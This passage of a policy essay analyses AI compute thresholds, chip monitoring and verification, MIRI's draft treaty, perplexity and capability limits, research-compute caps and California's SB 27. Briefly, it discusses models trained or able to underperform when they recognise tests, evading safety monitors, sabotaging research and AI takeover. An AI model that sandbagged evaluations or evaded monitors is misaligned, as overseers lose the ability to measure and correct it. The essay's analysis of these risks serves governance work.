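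For frontier models, Mowshowitz would put the added risk far above either number and Moore presumably far below, and neither can prove it. For a new protein model trained with 10^21 FLOP, the risk of a worldwide catastrophe is much easier to accept, provided that somebody has tested whether the model can help with weapons. The benefits of faster science are therefore a good reason to raise a ban from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP now, or to exempt specialised models up to that level, but not to let the limit keep rising afterwards. If g has reached 9 and the gains extend to small runs, in 2.1 years a run of 10^22 FLOP will match one of 10^24 FLOP today, the level at which MIRI's ban begins.

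## What a lower limit asks of chip monitoring

A government that lowers a compute limit also has to detect smaller training runs. Inspectors who don't want to rely on a developer's own figures have to start from the hardware and find out how many chips there are, where they are and what they have been doing. The number of chips a run needs is

n = L ÷ (u × T)

where L is the limit in FLOP, u is the useful speed of one chip and T is the length of the run in seconds. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so an H100 that performs 10^15 useful operations a second gets through 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

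Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, roughly estimate how hard it is to find sites with different numbers of chips. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear how hard sites with 1,000 chips are to find, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The table applies these estimates to a 90-day run and shows how long the same run would take on 16 chips, the most the treaty would allow at an unmonitored site.

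| Limit | H100s for a 90-day run | Could governments find the site? | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | Probably | 198 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | Unclear | 20 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | Unclear, perhaps difficult | 2 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 | Almost certainly not | 1 week |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1, for 28 hours | Almost certainly not | Under 2 hours |

A government can enforce a limit of 10^26 by finding large clusters, because their size and power use make them hard to hide. At 10^24, the hardware needed is about sixteen servers with eight chips each, which could fit in one room. At 10^22, two chips are enough, so a government can't enforce a limit at or below that level by looking for clusters. It would have to keep track of nearly every AI chip or trust people to obey.

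### Which tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, sorts twenty ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. Most of those that deal with buildings and paperwork exist, but most that would measure training inside the chip are still designs.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, customs data, cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection |
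| Near term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several governments sign, networking limits built into chips |

Monitoring would start at the factory, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

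Production records don't cover chips that companies have already sold. The draft therefore gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip ceiling, move it into a declared facility and register its location and serial numbers. To find the clusters, officials could use sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites and working down, which would keep the work within inspectors' capacity but give states more time to hide smaller sites.

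Data centres could report on how customers use the registered chips. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work. Each company's billing records also cover only its own cloud, and they leave out chips that people own.

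*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. An illustrative report in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Anthropic has voluntarily published figures on its allocation. But Lifland points out that a company can get around almost any restriction on research if it has compute that nobody effectively monitors. Auditors therefore need a reliable list of a company's chips before the percentages are of much use.

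Inspection is the most familiar tool and needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. The same approach could work for large data centres, but inspecting every office or laboratory with a couple of H100s would take far too much labour.

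A trustworthy counter inside each chip would help most with low limits, because it would work wherever the chip was. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner determined to cheat could defeat them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Each block would hold an allowance of computation and shut down an essential circuit unless a regulator renewed the allowance. Another design would put a single monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip.

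Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, according to an estimate cited in the taxonomy, and the new chips would need another four years to become common. A programme that began now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. Scher and colleagues think adding security to existing chips might take only one or two years once the technology exists and officials have located the chips.

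The counters wouldn't need to be impossible to defeat. The taxonomy argues that cheating should cost a company more than complying, and that a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find. The IAEA's safeguards work on a similar principle.

Little of this was ready in December 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again.

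### Low limits inside large data centres

Inspectors who find a large data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. Ten thousand H100s working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^22 in 17 minutes and 10^20 in ten seconds. To enforce a limit of 10^22 there, inspectors would have to account for almost everything the chips did, all day, so monthly visits would be useless.

Counting FLOP may also be harder than checking that no training happens at all. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares verifying that chips only run permitted models with verifying that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a FLOP limit. Lui calls the second arguably more demanding, although it allows some training to continue.

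With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slower cables could keep a cluster useful for running models but not for training them. This is a practical way to enforce a very low limit in a large data centre, but it turns the limit into a ban on training there, so permitted small runs would have to move to separate machines. The method could also stop working because, according to the taxonomy, training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

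### The 16-chip ceiling

MIRI's draft defines a cluster by computing power, so that it covers other chips as well as H100s. Any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed that limit, even if their owner used them separately.

The ceiling protects the ban at 10^24 FLOP by making a secret run very slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, a run that "would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected". This assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's licensing begins, in 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues accept that people could feasibly do this on undeclared chips. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the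 treaty would therefore depend heavily on developers choosing to ask for permission.

Even the two-year delay depends on officials finding larger clusters, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft leaves open lowering the limit to eight chips, which would double the time needed to reach 10^24 to four years but make clusters over the limit even harder to find.

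One reader of the proposal objected that a limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs, which had not caused a catastrophe, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 chips running at half the H100's 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years to match them. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 chips, which would take around 50 years to train a frontier model even if methods became ten times as efficient.

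MIRI replied that the treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the figure in the objection, and that this difference explains most of the disagreement. It added that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. Another reader thought a small cluster wouldn't have enough memory for a frontier run, and somebody else pointed out that methods had improved far more than tenfold in the past 50 years.

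The reply's arithmetic is right. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so a 64-chip ceiling would badly weaken a ban at that level. It would be reasonable for a ban near the 2025 frontier, provided that methods stopped improving. If methods improved threefold a year, the tenfold allowance would last only about two years. The disagreement over chips is mostly about which models are dangerous. A higher ceiling wouldn't solve the problem of finding small sites, since Scher and colleagues expect difficulty finding any site with fewer than 100 chips.

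Lower bans would need much lower ceilings. By the formula, keeping the two-year delay with a ban at 10^22 FLOP would require a ceiling of 0.16 of an H100, which is not much more than a good gaming card. A ban at 10^20 FLOP would require a ceiling of 1.6 trillion useful operations a second, which a good laptop can reach, and nobody could move every such computer into a monitored building.

### How governments could lose the option

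Barnett argues that governments may one day want to restrain AI but no longer be able to. Two of the main causes are the spread of chips and continued improvement in training methods, and each makes the other worse. A better method can make a hidden stock of chips dangerous when it was once too small to matter, and the more chips there are outside monitored facilities, the greater that danger becomes.

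Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett agrees that this makes tracking much easier. But a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply that is. If 1% of chips stay untracked while the total grows tenfold, the number of untracked chips grows tenfold too. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they may leave no sales records. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty begins, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

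Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster size that requires monitoring must fall threefold a year. Starting at 16 H100s, it would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. Barnett thinks this kind of governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Distributed training, which spreads one run across machines in different places, could bring that point closer. According to the taxonomy, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A limit on each site restrains such projects much less than a limit on each owner would, but the owner limit would be harder to check. MIRI's draft would restrict research on distributed training methods.

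Suppose a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today is dangerous, and counters built into chips become common in five and a half years, the shortest time in the taxonomy's estimate. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year until then, training the same model will take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 31 H100s for 90 days. If they cut it to a sixth each year, one H100 could do it in two months. Small runs may not gain this quickly, and one chip may not have enough memory. Even so, counters could arrive after they would have been most useful, unless governments also restrict research or require companies to modify existing chips.

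Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse. The almost irreversible ones include better methods, new approaches to AI, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Creating such a model is almost irreversible even if the developer never releases it, because no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Training the model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so a treaty that doesn't cover 16-chip clusters can't stop people from using a dangerous model that leaks.

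The spread of chips is less final. Barnett's summary lists it as difficult to reverse, but in the discussion Barnett writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Company lobbying, weak enforcement and a state's refusal to admit inspectors are reversible, because governments can change their minds. This difference is a good reason to act first on chips and methods, even while a treaty is politically out of reach. Trust also takes time to build. Anthropic has warned that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

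Barnett would start by having governments locate existing chips, fight smuggling and require location verification on new chips. Governments would also discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent from large data centres instead. Barnett considers these burdens small compared with those of a halt. Locating large clusters is probably inexpensive, but steering small buyers to the cloud would make university laboratories' research depend on a few companies.

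No one can identify the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends acting early. A government can't work out from this advice, or from MIRI's comparison with driving in fog, how much caution is enough. Barnett also grants that these measures matter less to a government that is content with company reports or legal liability. California can enforce a duty at 10^26 FLOP with fines and whistleblowers, without a counter in every chip.

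### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

After Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, some readers wondered whether it was already too late for treaties. backslashN wrote the next day that the disclosure seemed like "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on verifying compute, such as Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. Plan A would make improvements in methods public, on the theory that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner, and backslashN asked whether they already had.

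Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought the disclosure made secret projects look easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Methods also seemed to be improving more easily than expected, and under Plan A a secret project would get the improvements without having to develop them itself.

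If Nesov is right, secretly training a copy of Fable 5 would take 12,900 H100s running for 90 days, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site that large. On 16 chips, the training would take 198 years. The disclosure therefore doesn't mean that small unmonitored clusters are dangerous today. But many Claude models took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a model that took 10^25 would need only 1,290 chips for 90 days. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could find a cluster that small.

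The time left is also short. The compute needed to match Fable 5 will fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, or in 2.6 years if they improve sixfold. After that, 16 chips could supply that much compute in two years. A treaty that published every improvement would depend on its inspectors finding smaller clusters each year, while MIRI's would depend on its research ban. 2001zhaozhao's conclusion that the pause would have to be shorter seems better supported than backslashN's fear that the time has already run out.

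### Privacy, secrecy and state power

The cheapest forms of monitoring, such as reports of chip-hours, reveal little about a customer's work. Stronger proof usually requires more information, and perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension", according to the taxonomy. Cryptographic methods could eventually let a developer prove how much compute a run used without revealing the model. Such proofs could use the secure mode on Nvidia's AI chips, but in April 2026 that mode didn't yet support jobs that ran across several chips.

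MIRI's draft treaty would weaken commercial secrecy. To get a run approved, a developer would have to disclose code and data that might include medical records or trade secrets. The treaty's staff would have only supervised access, and inspectors could not remove storage devices, but the staff would share information about the run with both the American and Chinese governments. A start-up with one valuable idea might reasonably decide not to apply. Militaries could get less intrusive inspections for sensitive sites, though other countries might then see the treaty as unfair.

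A country that can switch off chips remotely has power over everyone who buys them, and the United States currently dominates the supply. Some designers would require several governments to agree before a chip shuts down, but nobody has worked out the details. At home, an oppressive government could use a chip registry to find its critics, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals from getting compute.

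Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse their system, which centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They would limit abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their argument has some force if the alternative is superintelligence within a few years, but it can't justify the same intrusion for a protein model or a student's thesis.

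Scher and colleagues themselves reject monitoring on that scale. They doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and say trying is "certainly not morally desirable". A government could still pass a ban at 10^20 or 10^22 FLOP and enforce it through cloud records, whistleblowers and penalties after the fact. Universities and established companies would mostly obey, but someone with two chips who wanted to avoid detection could ignore the ban with little risk.

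## Limits on something other than training compute

A government that wants to slow AI development can limit things other than training compute. In the second half of 2026, researchers, AI companies and a California senator proposed limits on how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how much of a company's compute goes to research, and how much the company spends on that research. These proposals mostly target the largest developers, who need fewer FLOP each year to reach a given ability. They would do little to restrict people with very little compute, such as a student renting two chips.

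### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first of them. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. By the formula, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training.

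Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to share this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's own results and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's main monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning models write before they answer. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

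Loss falls as models improve, so loosening a limit on loss means permitting a lower loss. A safety result would trigger the change, regardless of the date. The big advantage over a FLOP limit is that nobody has to estimate g, the yearly gain from better methods. If a new method makes pretraining more efficient, the model reaches the limit after fewer operations, and the developer has to stop sooner.

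*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A limit on FLOP would miss whatever part of that acceleration came from better methods. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

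Companies can't compare their losses yet, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the terms in the formula add up to 80 for both. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first reports a loss of 0.80 and the second 0.64. The second model would seem to have passed Pachocki's danger zone already. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is indeed easy, since evaluators could test every model on the same text and divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

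Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December raised a harder problem, which is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
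| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A low loss therefore shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov took 19 openly downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models, so progress would continue at about 52% of its usual speed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result held whether the test text was code, web pages or other material, which weakens another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's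 use of code distorts its curve. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' models, especially under an actual limit. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so 52% may well be too low.

Kaplan fears that companies will scale up reinforcement learning if only pretraining has a limit, and warns that this may be more dangerous than scaling up pretraining. Mowshowitz agrees in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse.

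The limit is also easy to game, because a developer only has to make its model look worse at predicting the test text. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. If the test text is code, a less obvious trick would be to leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Keeping the text secret wouldn't prevent that. In the comments under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

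Stein-Perlman also objects that methods would keep improving under a limit on finished models, which would create an overhang, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The second problem leaves the milestone in Pachocki's proposal largely undefined so far. Supporters make a more modest claim. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around, and Kaplan considers it a far better guide to ability than total training compute. Whether perplexity is used for tracking or for setting limits, somebody outside the companies has to check the numbers. Neither of OpenAI's essays on limits names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan would place independent evaluators inside the companies.

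### Measured ability

A limit on measured ability would cover reinforcement learning too. The best-known general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a test is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get half the points. Researchers fit all these numbers together from many results, so they can add harder tests without starting again.

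A regulator could forbid models that score above a certain limit on the Epoch index and raise that limit by a few points a year. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes rules that limit the rate of progress as speed limits. The best score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to the trend Ivanov cites. If the limit rose by five points a year, developers would need more than three years to make the progress they now make in one. The index reflects gains from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning as well as compute, so improving a model in any of these ways would bring it closer to the limit.

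The usual objection to limits based on test scores is that a score exists only after training, which may be too late to prevent theft or internal use of the model. Forecasts could help a little. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models would do as agents. Some predict a test score directly from training compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then derive the score from it. But a forecast from release dates describes the progress of the whole field, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether one company's planned run is dangerous.

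Evaluators could also test the model at several points during training and stop the run when it gets close to the limit, as David Dalrymple's inspectors would. This works less well near the end of training, because a short period of reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability. The limit could instead apply to how a company uses a model. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could train a model above a certain score but not use it for AI research. This avoids the need for a forecast but doesn't address the risk of theft.

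Capability scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the current trend, that interval spans about five months of progress. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro was legal. A rule would have to specify whether the central estimate or the top of the interval counts, and the choice could delay a company by a couple of months.

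Tests are also getting too easy. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests are still hard enough to show this. It suggests using problems that nobody has solved. These are hard enough, but nobody can tell how hard each one is, so a model's failure is difficult to interpret.

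Companies now want high scores, but a limit would give them a reason to want low ones, and they could train a model to do badly when it recognises a test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could briefly train the model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out abilities it already has, and use AI systems to search the company's records for signs of training to underperform. The AI Futures Project also recommends keeping some tests private. Kaplan accepts that developers can game an ability index but expects this to hurt them more than gaming loss would. That seems right, because a model that is bad at programming is hard to sell. But Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when people are testing them, in which case a model could score below its true ability without any instruction from its developer.

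According to Faisal, Kaplan would therefore combine an ability score, a direct test of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

### Compute spent on research

Limits on loss or ability restrict the finished model but leave a company free to improve its methods. A limit on research compute slows that improvement because it covers the experiments, data generation and AI agents that a limit on single training runs misses. It could therefore reduce g as well as the size of runs, which is why Stein-Perlman prefers it.

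In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed setting minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to uses other than making their models more capable. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving its models' capabilities. Officials would regularly test the best models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would amount to a pause.

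The proposal would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, instead of relying on officials to tell safety research from ordinary research. Officials would struggle to do that because many projects are both. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But researchers might avoid working with their company's best methods for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% minimum, see whether the research was useful, and then raise the minimum to about 25%.

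By November, Larsen and Dean had proposed a simpler version of the project, a direct cap of 15% on research that makes models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, convert the hours into a common unit, and have AI and human reviewers classify each job. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

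Unlike a cap on the amount of compute used for such research, a cap on its share lets the research grow as the company's total compute grows. Suppose a company that now uses 64% of its compute on such research has to cut this to 15%. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the world, it will be doing as much research as before in about eighteen months. To slow research for longer, officials would have to keep lowering the percentage. A cap on the amount would not loosen as companies grow, but officials would have to decide how much to allow each one. Equal amounts would hurt the biggest companies most, and freezing every company at its present level would protect their lead.

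Felipe Calero proposes combining a hard cap with a progressive tax, whose rate would rise with the amount of research compute. The tax would discourage the largest programmes before they reached the cap, and officials could adjust it in small steps. The richest companies might just pay the tax, so the cap would matter more for them.

Leicht says such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they seem fairly easy to game. A company might record research as safety work or as serving customers. It might also pay another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips, or train on its own customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. In the supplements to their proposal, Larsen and Dean concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think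 extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%.

### Waiting periods and SB 27

A waiting period, or deployment lag, stops a company from using its newest models for AI research for a set period. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of nine months. If the Epoch index keeps rising at its recent rate, the models used for research would be about 12 points behind the best ones. If progress were twice as fast, the same wait would put them 25 points behind, so the rule automatically becomes stricter when AI starts to improve AI quickly. Officials could also tighten it by lengthening the wait. The waiting period would also give people outside the company time to study a model before it could sabotage research or influence the training of its successor.

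elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research compute as equally good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag does most of its work later, when AI does more of the research. They would use both if politics allowed. Evan Hubinger argues for blocking internal use instead of reallocating compute, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

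California may try both through SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. State Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project are sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. *Analyzing SB 27* is the most detailed account, written by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

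From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of compute that "very large frontier developers" could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. The limit would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

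The waiting-period rule would take effect on the same day, and the length of the period is also left blank. The period starts when the developer last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the developer's own designs or training methods. The rule covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

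The California Office of Emergency Services would have unusually broad powers to move these limits, with more control over the pace of AI than any rule in force gives a regulator. From July 2027 it could restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways and set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on ability.

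The developers would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities, their use of compute, and what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work. But the bill requires independent verification only from October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. Lifland and colleagues say the regulator would have no power to audit until then. They also object that each developer could count operations and assign chips in whatever way made its research share look smallest.

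Their main objection is to the exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP. They argue that methods now improve so quickly that a company's new model below that limit can beat the older, larger models it could use after a waiting period of several months. The company could then do its research with small new models and ignore the waiting period.

Whether they are right depends on g and on how much compute the older models took to train. With a nine-month wait, a new model just under 10^25 FLOP matches an old one of 10^26 only if methods improve more than 21-fold a year. That case is uncertain, because METR's measurements at Anthropic are consistent with values of g from about 8 to 36, depending on the assumptions. But if the old model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the new one can match it with improvement of only 4.3-fold a year. Many recent Claude models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, so the objection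 is probably correct for at least one of the companies the bill is meant to restrain. The exemption also has little purpose, since the $1 billion test already excludes small developers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

They expect the bill to gain a year or so at best and worry that it will come too late. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, which leaves less than three months before the first deadline. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 anyway, though he says the risk of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement would have been too great a year earlier. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe also supports it. The OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes some of its provisions but worries about fractional compute caps.

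### The size of the developer

SB 27 uses research spending to decide which companies must follow its limits. A spending test can cover a company that does a lot of research without training any single enormous model, as Anthropic seems to do. It also exempts universities and start-ups, no matter how low the accompanying FLOP threshold is.

Legislators can tighten the test by lowering the dollar amount. If they leave it unchanged, the test loosens even faster than a fixed FLOP threshold would. If the price of computing halves every two years and methods improve threefold a year, a fixed training budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. A company could stay under $1 billion and still, a few years later, train models far more capable than those of the companies the legislature meant to cover. Inflation would slowly have the opposite effect, bringing smaller companies over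 the line.

A law can also combine a spending test with a FLOP threshold. The duty can apply only to developers that exceed both, as in SB 27, or to any developer that exceeds either. The table applies SB 27's numbers to four imaginary developers.

| Developer | 10^25 FLOP alone | $1 billion alone | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $5 billion, largest model 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
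| Spends $5 billion, every model below 10^25 FLOP | Free | Covered | Free | Covered |
| Spends $80 million, largest model 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Free | Free | Covered |
| Spends $5 million, largest model 10^24 FLOP | Free | Free | Free | Free |

Requiring both keeps the rule narrow. That suits a cap on research compute, because a company that spends $80 million can't do research on the scale the cap is meant to slow. But a narrow rule is much less suitable for safeguards against misuse, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer's budget.

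SB 27's $1 billion cap counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to exploit this by moving research to smaller models. Start-ups could also do AI research with a large developer's newest model, without waiting and without using up the developer's cap, and the results might reach the developer. A company could split into several, so a spending test has to add up the budgets of firms under common ownership. Focal News reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, so if even one escaped the cap, there would be a large gap in coverage.

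### Where a FLOP threshold still fits

FLOP remains the easiest of these quantities to know in advance, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. Suppose a developer has to register any planned run above 10^25 FLOP. Evaluators then measure the model's loss on a text they control at several points during pretraining, and test its abilities during and after reinforcement learning. The developer has no further obligations if the model turns out to be weak, but if it scores above the ability limit, the developer must add strong safeguards or wait until the limit rises.

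The weakness of such a filter is that nobody evaluates the increasingly capable models below it. One way to correct this without burdening universities is to combine the filter with the company size test. The few companies above $1 billion would submit every new model they use for research, whatever its training compute, and everyone else would submit only models above the FLOP line. Evaluators would then spend most of their time where new dangers are likely to appear first.

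A FLOP threshold can also serve as a backstop, a ceiling that applies even when the other measure suggests that a model is safe. Evaluators might accept a falsely high loss figure, or a model might hide its abilities during tests. Requiring special approval for any run above 10^27 FLOP would limit the damage from those errors. The ceiling would have to come down as methods improved, but setting it wrong by a factor of two or three would matter less than it does when FLOP is the only limit. A backstop works best at high levels, where runs need large clusters that inspectors can look for. At 10^22 FLOP, two chips are enough, so the backstop would not catch a run that the other measure had missed.

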